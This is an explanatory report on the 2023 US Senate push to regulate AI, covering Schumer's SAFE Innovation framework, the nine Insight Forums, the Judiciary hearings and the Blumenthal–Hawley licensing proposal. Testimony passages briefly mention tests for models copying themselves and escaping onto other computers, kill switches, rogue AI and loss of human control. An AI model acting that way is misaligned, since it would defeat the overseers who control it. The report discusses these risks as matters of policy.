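# The US Congress and AI in 2023: Schumer's Insight Forums, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and why no major law passed

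## Choosing an agenda: Congress in early 2023 and Schumer's SAFE Innovation framework

In 2023 the United States Senate tried to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways, but neither produced a major law. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader and a Democrat from New York, published a statement of principles called the SAFE Innovation framework, then convened the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings of senators with invited experts. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, held public hearings and proposed requiring developers of powerful AI models to get a license.

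The push followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, recalled in Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* that the sudden arrival of such systems "hit most of us like a big bang." By April 2023 Schumer had promised a bipartisan bill.

Senators were in a hurry partly because they regretted their inaction on social media. Opening a hearing on 16 May, Blumenthal said that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and "failed to seize that moment," according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes Hawley as calling that failure "nearly an unmitigated disaster." The newsletter Wake Up To Politics counts almost no federal laws on social media in this century. Even the Kids Online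 Safety Act, which passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, never got a vote in the House of Representatives. Senators of both parties concluded that they should act early on AI. But Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said at the same hearing that the Senate existed to do "just the opposite: slow things down."

### What a bill needed

The parties split control of the 118th Congress, which ran from January 2023 to January 2025. Republicans had won the House by 222 seats to 213, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 118th Congress by the Numbers*. In the Senate, 48 Democrats and three independents who sat with them outnumbered 49 Republicans.

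A new Senate bill normally goes to the one committee with jurisdiction over its main subject, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. The committee's chair chooses which of the many referred bills get a hearing or a markup, the meeting where members vote on amendments and on sending the bill to the full chamber. AI fits this system badly because a broad bill covers subjects that belong to different committees, such as copyright (Judiciary) and military AI (Armed Services).

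The majority leader usually proposes which bills the full Senate takes up, but he cannot force a vote on them. Senate rules set no time limit on most debate, so a minority can delay a bill by threatening to prolong debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes, even though passing the bill takes only a simple majority. With 51 votes on his side, Schumer needed at least nine Republicans to end debate. The process also takes days of floor time. Senators can skip it by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks this.

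The House must then pass the identical text, and in 2023 its Republican leaders largely decided what came to a vote there. Finally, the president must sign the bill, or each chamber must override a veto by a two-thirds vote. A bill that has not completed these steps by the end of the two-year Congress expires.

### From the April announcement to the working group

The first version of Schumer's framework was more specific than the one he became known for. Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, the April 2023 announcement, named four "guardrails": Who, Where, How and Protect. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), a company would identify who had trained an algorithm and for what audience, disclose where its data came from, explain how it arrived at its responses, and keep it within "transparent and strong ethical boundaries." The framework's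 one firm requirement was that companies let independent experts test a system before each public release or update, and let users see the results.

Some critics thought even that duty was too soft. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that had not taken part in the conversations with Schumer's office, called audits "a fairly weak foundation." She argued that they leave under-resourced third parties to police some of the richest companies in the world.

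Majority Leader Schumer and the three senators who would run the effort with him first met as the AI Working Group on 17 May, the day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress in sworn testimony to regulate AI. Bloomberg Government's profile explains why the other three were included. Young had been Schumer's chief Republican negotiator on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that supported American semiconductor manufacturing, and he feared that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. Mike Rounds of South Dakota was the top Republican on the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel, and he credited AI-informed cancer treatment with giving his late wife about five more months to live. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat and an engineer, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019.

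Schumer offered the CHIPS Act as the model for AI legislation, saying in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Schumer meets with bipartisan group of senators to build a coalition* (2023) that it too had "involved a lot of committees, inputs and views." The comparison made the new project look more promising than it was. Bloomberg Government noted that lawmakers had worked on semiconductor legislation for years before it passed. That law also mostly gave companies money, whereas an AI law would have imposed obligations on them.

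The group had also not decided what it would produce. In Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* (2023), Rounds floated a wide-ranging bill modeled on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. He also said the group was "not taking ownership of the concept" and was only "providing an avenue for lots of different avenues to coalesce." Don Beyer, a House Democrat from Virginia, expected separate bills on bias, privacy and other issues, saying, "Big comprehensive bills, they're really hard to pass."

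The senators first wanted their colleagues to learn about AI. In a letter of 6 June, Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) invited all senators to three closed briefings, one on the current state of AI, one on its next decade and American leadership in the field, and one on its use by the US military, intelligence agencies and foreign adversaries. Schumer described them in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings* as the first briefings on AI for the whole Senate. The first took place on 13 June and the other two were due in July, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Continues Push for AI Framework* (2023).

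### The framework, part by part

Schumer presented the SAFE Innovation framework on 21 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability, and the framework places innovation ahead of all four. Schumer called innovation "our north star" in his prepared remarks, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, and argued that it depends on safety, because innovation will slow or stop if the public thinks AI is unsafe. This was a clever way to present regulation to Republicans and industry, but it gives no guidance for cases where safety and innovation conflict, such as when a safety test delays a product.

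Under innovation Schumer put four questions to Congress:

1. How should AI developers balance collaboration with competition?
2. How much should the federal government intervene through taxes and spending, if at all?
3. What is the right balance between private AI systems and open ones?
4. How can the country keep innovation and competition open to everyone, and not only to a few powerful companies?

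He left all four open. When his host at CSIS pressed him on the last, he said "It's balance" and added that he did not want two or three companies to dominate, according to the CSIS (2023) transcript.

Schumer used "security" to cover both keeping American advances in AI away from hostile governments and criminal groups and dealing with job losses. He warned that AI was already disrupting work for tens of millions of people, that trucking and manufacturing could be next, and that college graduates would be affected too. He compared it with globalization, which had raised wealth while hollowing out some communities, and said that Congress had been "far too slow" to help. Senate Democrats' *SAFE Innovation Framework*, the one-page written version, lists "mitigating and responding to job loss" as an objective but specifies no program or funding for it.

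In the speech, Schumer addressed accountability mostly by asking about abuses. He asked what would stop companies from using AI to track children, prey on people with addictions, or discriminate by race in hiring, and how musicians and writers would get credit and payment when someone else used their work. The written version adds misinformation and liability, meaning who pays when a system causes harm. Schumer wanted Congress to prohibit some practices but did not say which, and he warned that the alternative was "a total free for all."

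*The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank opposed to heavy regulation, objected to that last claim. It pointed out that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Food and Drug Administration already had powers that reach AI products, and that courts could apply the ordinary law of negligence and product liability. The objection is fair, and it shows that Congress needed to find the gaps in existing law, which the framework did not attempt. It does not establish how large those gaps were.

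Schumer used "foundations" to mean democratic values, especially elections. He feared that campaigns might use fabricated but believable footage of candidates as early as 2024, and that China would write the world's rules for AI if America did not. He asked Congress to set norms for the proper use of AI and to protect elections. This was the part of his framework most likely to divide the parties, because a rule against election falsehoods regulates speech. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* later warned that, with the speech disputes of the social media era unresolved, content regulation was "likely to shatter any bipartisan consensus on AI policy." Schumer seems to have seen this danger, since he assured his audience that he did not mean "imposing one viewpoint."

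Explainability got the most attention, and it is the weakest part of the framework. Schumer said that users should be able to ask why an AI system chose one answer over another and get a simple reply. He argued that the other goals might be impossible to achieve without this. But he also said that even experts "don't always know why these algorithms produce the answers they do," and that forcing companies to reveal their algorithms would damage innovation and help adversaries. He proposed requiring companies to develop a system that gives users the reasons in plain terms, and relying on the companies' ingenuity to work out how.

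Secrecy alone would not defeat this plan, since a bank can tell an applicant why it refused a loan without publishing its scoring formula. The first admission is a bigger problem. If the developer does not know why the model gave an answer, the law cannot make it explain, and a company might comply by supplying text that merely sounds right. Blumenthal's hearing in May had already provided an example. He had asked ChatGPT why it chose certain themes for a speech in his style, and it replied that he had a strong record on consumer protection and civil rights. Nothing in the exchange showed whether that was how the program had arrived at its text. R Street Institute also objected on practical grounds, arguing that perfect explainability is impossible and that demanding it before launch would cause delay and expense.

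The one-page version of the framework is more workable. Under "Explain," it would have Congress determine what information the government needs from developers and what the public needs to know "about an AI system, data, or content." A statute can require such disclosures. Schumer never said whether he wanted a bill to require these or a reason for every answer an AI system gives.

### A new process

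The second half of the speech was about method. In an ordinary hearing, Schumer said, each senator asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated issues, and by the time Congress acted that way "AI will have evolved into something new." He proposed to seat developers, scientists, labor representatives, civil society advocates and skeptics around one table, where they would argue and "forge consensus," doing "years of work in a matter of months." He listed ten subjects for the forums:

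- asking the right questions
- AI innovation
- copyright and intellectual property
- use cases and risk management
- the workforce
- national security
- guarding against doomsday scenarios
- AI's role in social life
- transparency, explainability and alignment (making systems act on human values)
- privacy and liability

The committees, rather than the forums, would write the bills, and Schumer called them "the key drivers" of Congress's response. He named five chairs, including Durbin, Maria Cantwell of the Commerce Committee and Mark Warner of the Intelligence Committee, and said he had asked the chairs a week earlier to seek out their Republican counterparts. He also invited input from senators already active on AI, including Blumenthal and Hawley. In his prepared text, the chairs would help develop proposals. According to the CSIS transcript, he added when speaking that they would do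 so "once they hear from our forums." This mattered for the timetable because the first forum was due in September. Asked when legislation would come, he refused to set a deadline and said that "months would be the proper timeline."

### Principles before text

Schumer had a reasonable case for beginning this way. Congress could build on decades of earlier law in labor, health care or defense, but it had little on AI, and most senators were still learning what the technology did. He also needed Republican votes, and potential partners may join more readily when they can still shape the bill. Schumer told his CSIS audience that his staff had consulted more than 100 groups and that almost everyone liked the idea of safe innovation. Such agreement is easy to get, however, because a company and its fiercest critic can both endorse accountability before a bill specifies who is liable for what.

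The main argument against Schumer's plan was that it would take too long. Holding forums in the autumn and then drafting bills in several committees would push any vote toward the election year of 2024. House efforts were "more scattershot," Fortune (2023) reported, and Republican leaders had set out no ambitious goals. Semafor's *Schumer push marks the summer of AI regulation* (2023) noted that the European Parliament had advanced its draft AI Act the week before the speech. Schumer told CSIS that no foreign proposal had "captured the imagination of the world" and that most had been "quite quick," although the EU's act had been years in the making.

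R Street Institute also argued that narrow bills, such as one keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, had better odds because each subject added to a bill gives more lawmakers and lobbies a reason to block it. The AI caucus's record gives this some support. The caucus had promoted 15 bipartisan bills that became law, but they covered easy subjects such as AI research and the government's own use of AI. A narrow scope does not protect a bill that threatens somebody's livelihood. R Street's own example of failure was legislation on driverless cars, a narrow topic, which truck drivers and trial lawyers had stalled.

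Starting from principles was defensible in June 2023, but it is harder to defend dropping the one firm duty from April, independent testing before release. That was the closest Schumer had to a provision that committees could draft, amend or reject, yet it appears in neither the speech nor the one-page framework. Only a passing mention of how AI is "audited" remained.

Schumer warned that "success is not guaranteed" and that it might prove "exceedingly difficult for legislation to tackle every single issue." If so, he said, Congress should still pursue whatever solutions could win some consensus. By September, just before the first forum, Young was describing a more modest plan than a comprehensive act. He told Bloomberg Government that the group's strategy was to identify existing laws that could apply to AI and adapt the legal framework as needed, which was close to what R Street had recommended.

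## From testimony to a proposal: the Senate hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

While Schumer kept to general principles, Blumenthal and Hawley looked for provisions they could write into a bill. They worked through the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which Blumenthal chaired with Hawley as the top Republican. They held three hearings on AI between May and September 2023, and their central idea, licensing, came up at the first.

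### The idea of a license

On 16 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman wanted the scheme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at nearly everything, and did not think the models of 2023 needed it.

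Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI, proposed a process modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA), in which a developer would have to persuade outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, asked her if the country needed a new agency, and she answered, "I don't think so." When he asked whether AI tools should need a license, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes."

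### The July hearing

Blumenthal opened the 25 July hearing by saying he wanted to move from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws." The Senate Judiciary Committee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Some steps in making them require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, which helps to prevent attacks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. They found that the tools of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably." Amodei extrapolated the trend and saw a substantial risk that in two to three years AI would fill in all of them and allow many more people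 to carry out large-scale attacks. He later named 2025 and 2026 as the likely years.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The timing fits Amodei's warning, but Anthropic had not ruled out the danger, which is weaker evidence than showing that it exists.

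Amodei made three requests:

1. The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from the equipment that makes chips to the models stored on companies' servers, so that hostile governments and criminals cannot get hold of them.
2. New models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside organizations and by the government's national security experts.
3. Congress should pay for research on testing itself, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a planned national research resource for AI.

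He said the second request depended on the third. Companies could not easily find everything dangerous a model might do without first releasing it widely. Until they could, he said, any regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp."

Amodei did not ask for licenses, and he called himself "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or an existing one should run the tests. A mandatory test, like a license, can stop a release, but it applies to one model. A license also gives a regulator continuing power over the company, which must keep meeting conditions or lose the license.

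Bengio did ask for licenses, for both people and organizations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm and to allow independent audits. He named four factors that governments could act on:

- access, or who can use powerful systems and under what rules
- alignment with human values and the makers' intentions
- raw intellectual power, which depends on algorithms, computing resources and data
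- scope of action, or how much harm a system could do, either directly (through the internet, for example) or by influencing people

These give a regulator several ways to reduce the same risk. For instance, it could let a laboratory build a very capable model but restrict who uses it or keep it off the internet. Bengio estimated that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100," though he did not explain the calculation to the senators. He also argued for a single agency, because Congress could not foresee even a year ahead which rules it would need.

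Russell supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency, and added four rules. People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine. No algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being. Systems should have a kill switch, which must be activated if they break into other computers or copy themselves. The government should recall any system that breaks the rules, for example by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

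Russell considered recall especially important because no agency could match the roughly $10 billion a month that he said was going into AGI start-ups. If a company could not sell its system until it had proved that a failure would never recur, it would have to spend its own money on understanding the system. The rule would create a real incentive, but it was drastic, because developers had no reliable way to prevent errors like the one Marcus had described at the May hearing, in which a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. Under Russell's rule, the leading chatbots of 2023 might have had to leave the market.

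Hawley cared more about who owned the technology. He asked Amodei about press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei said this sounded "broadly correct." He added that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship mainly concerned computer hardware. Hawley then asked if Google planned to build Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening at present and that he could not speak about the future. Hawley concluded that a developer's promise of an ethical model means little if a larger company with different interests controls how people use it.

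Blumenthal raised the related worry that agencies often become "captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate." His remedy was a private right of action, which lets the person harmed sue even when the regulator does nothing. He also asked whether AI companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do, and all three witnesses said they should.

### What the framework proposed

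Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework a few days before the third hearing. The one-page text from Senator Blumenthal's office has five parts:

- Licensing: companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition would register with an independent oversight body and meet its conditions for a license.
- Liability: the oversight body and private citizens could take companies to court over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law shielding online services from most liability for users' posts, does not cover AI.
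- National security: export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violate human rights.
- Transparency: developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. Users would learn when they were dealing with AI, and providers would watermark deepfakes or otherwise disclose them.
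- Consumers and children: people would learn when AI was making a decision about them and could ask for a human to review it. They would control how AI systems used their personal data, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

Blumenthal told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 12 September that he could tie the proposals to specific comments by Altman and other witnesses. The witnesses had agreed much more about testing than about licenses or a new agency.

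| Witness | License | Checks on the system | New federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Yes, above a capability threshold | Tests before release and independent audits | Yes |
| Marcus | Yes, after a safety review | Review by outside scientists before wide release | Yes |
| Montgomery (IBM) | Possibly, for some tools | Impact assessments for high-risk uses | No |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Did not ask for one | Tests before release, some by government experts | No preference |
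| Bengio | Yes, for people and organizations | Evaluation and independent audits | Yes |
| Russell | Yes | Testing by third parties | Yes |

Other provisions also clearly came from the testimony. Amodei had asked for control of the supply chain. Montgomery and Russell had asked that users be told when they are dealing with a machine, and Montgomery had also asked that they be able to reach a real person.

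The senators left out some of what they had heard. The framework includes no money for the science of testing, so companies would have had to test their models to get a license while the tests remained as unreliable as Amodei had described. It gives the oversight body no stated power to recall a system. Its examples of "safety brakes" are notice and human review, which are much milder than Russell's kill switch.

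### A model goes through the framework

Suppose a company has built a general-purpose model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. It registers with the oversight body and supplies information about the model. To get a license, it must maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data handling, and serious incident reporting. The oversight body can audit the company during the application. Once licensed, the company releases the model, publishes the required disclosures, and gives independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model's performance.

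A few months later the model reveals a private person's medical history, which was in its training data. The company reports the incident, and the oversight body enters it in a public database. The oversight body can act against the company for the breach of privacy, and the person can sue. Congress might also let state attorneys general enforce the law, which the framework lists only as an option to consider.

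Several steps in this story depend on decisions the framework leaves open. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that needs a license but sets no threshold, so a company with a somewhat weaker model could not tell whether it needed one. The company must have a testing program, but the framework doesn't define what test result would block a release. It sets no fine for operating without a license and doesn't specify how a company could lose one. It calls the oversight body "new" at one point but leaves open whether this means a separate agency or an office inside an existing department.

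The framework's largest gap concerns openly released models. If the company had published its model for download, other people could have altered it and run it on their own computers. The framework does not specify whether the original developer would have to report what those copies did, or who would be liable for it.

### Industry and a law professor respond

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed the framework at the hearing on 12 September. He called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not enough on its own, since agencies such as the FDA would still have to judge AI in their own fields. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, was less supportive. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors could need licenses, but dismissed uncontrollable AGI as "science fiction" and thought regulators could effectively control only how people use and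 deploy models. He said the largest models fit on a USB drive and developers who could not build them in the United States would build them elsewhere.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought that much of AI policy consisted of "half measures," including audits, assessments and certifications, which companies can turn into box-ticking without changing their business. He wanted Congress to regulate how companies design AI systems, hold those companies to duties of loyalty and care, and ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. His criticism applies to the core of the framework, because a company could maintain all four programs required for a license and still sell a harmful product. The right to sue partly addresses this problem, since maintaining the programs would not necessarily protect the company in court.

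Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, raised questions that the bill's drafters would need to answer, including whether a company would need the license to train a model, sell it or use it. Smith answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy, and compared it with aviation, where the government certifies a new Boeing aircraft before an airline can fly it. Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at any given time or every model above a fixed level of capability.

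Smith had no answer to that. He said a model like GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well and would be relatively easy to regulate because few companies could afford to build one. But a university researcher might make a small open model that did only four things well, one of which was helping to create a dangerous virus. A threshold based on size or cost would miss it. Dally preferred to regulate models by their use, with strict rules for one that chooses medical procedures and few for one that controls a building's temperature. That works for specialized products but is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, had observed in May that such a model can write a joke for one user and election disinformation for the next.

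Hawley, who would boycott Schumer's first closed forum the next day, thanked Smith for answering questions in public, then pressed him to stop children under 18 from using Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Smith would not commit to raising the minimum age, which he and Hawley believed was 13. He said he was not asking for trust, and that this was why the framework had a licensing obligation. "There isn't a licensing obligation," Hawley replied. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, doubted there would be one soon. He said the Senate was not nearly ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose," and expected "baby steps."

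### The argument over licensing

IBM's objection was mainly about delay. Montgomery argued in May that existing regulators had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not hold up action on present risks. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, replied that those regulators lacked money and many necessary legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Blumenthal added in September that general safety laws had not removed the need for specific rules on cars and medical devices. These are good arguments for more regulation, but Congress could also act on them by strengthening existing agencies.

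Licensing could also help large companies dominate the market. The framework would impose strong conflict-of-interest rules on the oversight body's staff, to limit industry influence and the "revolving door" between the regulator and the companies it oversees. Together with private lawsuits, these rules are a reasonable defense against a regulator that protects the industry, but they don't reduce the cost of compliance, which is harder for a start-up to bear than for Microsoft. Altman and Smith both supported licenses that their own companies could afford, and it is impossible to tell from their testimony how much they were motivated by safety rather than protection from competitors. Smith did warn against making a license so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one.

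The dispute over open models is the hardest to settle. Dally argued that wide access to AI tools encourages innovation and prevents a few powerful firms from controlling them. At the July hearing, Amodei accepted that small and medium-sized open models were useful and that even the largest ones released by then posed limited risks, but he worried about later, more capable ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, change it or cut off a user, but it can do none of this after publishing the model. Bengio thought governments should stop further releases of large trained models. Russell compared publishing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, where a warning label would not free the seller from liability.

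Amodei's technical point is correct, so a licensing authority would have to decide before release, since it could not retrieve the copies afterwards. For the most capable models, that could amount to a ban on open release. Blumenthal recognized in July that the issue was complicated, but he and Hawley did not address it in the framework.

### From a license to an evaluation program

Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley introduced no licensing bill that year. On 29 September 2025, in the next Congress, they introduced a narrower measure, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's office said the bill's purpose was to track AI safety concerns about national security, civil liberties and labor protections.

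The bill settles several questions the framework had left open. It covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Congress would have to approve any change to that definition. The Department of Energy would run the program. Developers would have to take part and hand over, on request, material such as the model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior). Anyone who deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, and releasing an open-source model would count as deployment. The fixed threshold makes it easier for companies to know whether the law applies to them, but it would miss the small, dangerous model Smith had described.

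The bill is more precise than the framework, but it drops the license. The department would test for dangers such as loss of human control and give the developer a formal report, but the Senate text sets no pass mark. A developer that had cooperated fully could therefore release a model even after a very bad result. On licensing, the bill requires only that the department send Congress recommendations within 360 days of enactment. It also omits the private right of action, the public database of incidents, the conflict-of-interest rules and the protections for children.

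Requiring evidence first and choosing the regulation later should be easier for skeptical senators to accept, and it responds to Amodei's complaint that regulators did not yet know how to measure the risks. But it has not yet helped the bill advance. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which neither senator chairs, rather than Judiciary, where they had held their hearings.

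## Seeking consensus in private: the nine AI Insight Forums and the roadmap

On 13 September 2023, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's third AI hearing, Schumer held the first AI Insight Forum. The experts were to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen," as VentureBeat quoted him, rather than answer each senator in turn as at a hearing. The AI Working Group invited the speakers and moderated the discussion. Other senators and their staff could attend, but reporters and the public could not.

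The hosts published speakers' written statements from the later forums, such as the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. An appendix to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's 2024 report links to statements from every forum except the first. These are prepared texts, so outsiders have to rely on attendees for most of what people said in the room.

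### The first forum and the show of hands

Twenty-two people spoke on 13 September, according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023). They included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and IBM, along with leaders of labor unions and civil rights groups. The Washington Times (2023) reported that more than 60 senators came, by Schumer's count.

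Each speaker had three minutes on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, according to *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* noted that the other senators could submit written questions but could not question the speakers directly.

Attendees told Jalonick and O'Brien that Musk and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned that AI could threaten human existence. Zuckerberg talked about open and closed models, Gates talked about feeding the hungry, and IBM's Arvind Krishna opposed licensing. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic invited, tried to draw attention to harms AI was already causing. One attendee told Fortune (2023) that there seemed to be broad support for independent assessments of AI systems. Schumer had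 dropped a requirement for such assessments from his framework in June.

Schumer asked everyone whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI, and "every single person raised their hands," he said afterwards. This showed that nobody there was willing to oppose all oversight, at least in front of most of the Senate. But it gave the senators little help in writing a law, because people who raised their hands still disagreed about what the government should do. Krishna and Altman, for example, disagreed about licensing.

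The speakers were also a selected group. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attended only the second forum. The week before it, he published a manifesto that appeared to equate AI regulation with murder, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), a running record of all nine meetings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who was also at the second forum, still found the vote useful because he thought it let later discussions start from what regulation should do and how.

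### Who came to the nine forums

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Speakers | Senators besides the hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening discussion | 22 | More than 60, hosts included |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | At least 3 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | No count |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health care | 16 | No count |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 11 across forums 5 and 6 |
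| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | 11 across forums 5 and 6 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | 5 |

The speakers add up to 165, the same total given in *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023). This total counts appearances, so it includes at least four speakers twice, among them Schmidt and Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir.

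Senators' attendance fell sharply after the first forum. From 8 November on, Miller lists only one Republican senator other than the two who co-hosted: Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who came to the national security forum. The lists may omit senators who dropped in briefly. Mike Capps, head of the AI company Howso, saw many senators come and go at the seventh forum, and about 80 staff members taking notes. Schumer needed Republican votes, but the forums seem to have given him little time with Republicans who were not already working with him.

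The mix of speakers varied from forum to forum. About 60 percent of those at the first forum were prominent figures from technology companies. Over the first six forums, industry supplied 44 of 108 speakers, civil society nearly 40 and universities 14. Unions had five of the 15 seats at the workforce forum. The national security forum consisted mostly of technology executives, defense contractors and former officials, along with one union leader and representatives of two civil liberties groups.

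### Specific proposals

Before the seventh forum, Young said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little disagreement there had been over the role of government. The speakers did disagree, but some also gave the senators ideas specific enough to put into a bill.

At the fourth forum, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that some AI products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, did not seem to work for anyone. He wanted companies to disclose evidence that their products worked, and asked Congress to consider minimum performance standards for especially important decisions. Sixteen people shared two hours, which left little time to test such ideas. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about discrimination by banks' algorithms but did not get another turn.

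The sixth forum discussed liability. One company may supply the training data for an AI system, a second may build the model, and a third may turn it into a product. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Miller that most speakers thought the company best placed to prevent a harm should be liable for it. Many also argued that Section 230 should not protect generative AI.

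At the seventh forum, Cynthia Rudin of Duke University offered a better version of Schumer's explainability rule. For high-stakes decisions, she would allow a "black box" model, one whose reasoning people cannot follow, only if nobody could build an equally accurate model that people could understand. Companies would then not have to explain models they did not understand. The rule suits predictions about patients or defendants, where Rudin argues that simple models work well enough, but it would have little effect on chatbots, which had no equally capable substitute that people could understand.

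### The forum on doomsday scenarios

Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking for a discussion "in concrete and sober terms," according to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023). He gave one hour to long-term risks and one to solutions. His questions included whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, whether developers should publish their models' weights, and whether other countries would slow down if the United States did.

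He then gave each of the 17 participants thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for AGI, meaning how likely they thought it was to end in catastrophe or to turn out well. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He put his p(doom) in the double digits but saw little use in an exact number. He considered the risk unacceptably high whether it was "a coin flip, or two heads in a row, or Russian Roulette" (50, 25 or about 17 percent).

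Stuart Russell, who had supported licensing at the July hearing, rejected the question. "We're not just trying to predict the weather here," he told Miller, because people would decide what happened. The probability does depend on what governments and companies do, but senators deciding how strict to be would still want to know how likely a catastrophe was if they did nothing.

Russell also said that several people had put their p(doom) at zero, and that they were "almost perfectly" the ones with a financial interest. Outsiders cannot check this because there is no public record of the answers. Financial interest could also lead a major company to exaggerate the danger, since it might win regulations that keep out competitors. The forum discussed that suspicion too, and attendees said participants quickly dismissed it.

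Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a more careful case for skepticism. She put the risk from AGI in the same range as other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. But physicists can point to cosmic rays, which have long caused more energetic collisions in nature without destroying the Earth. The lack of any similar reassurance about AGI weakens her comparison.

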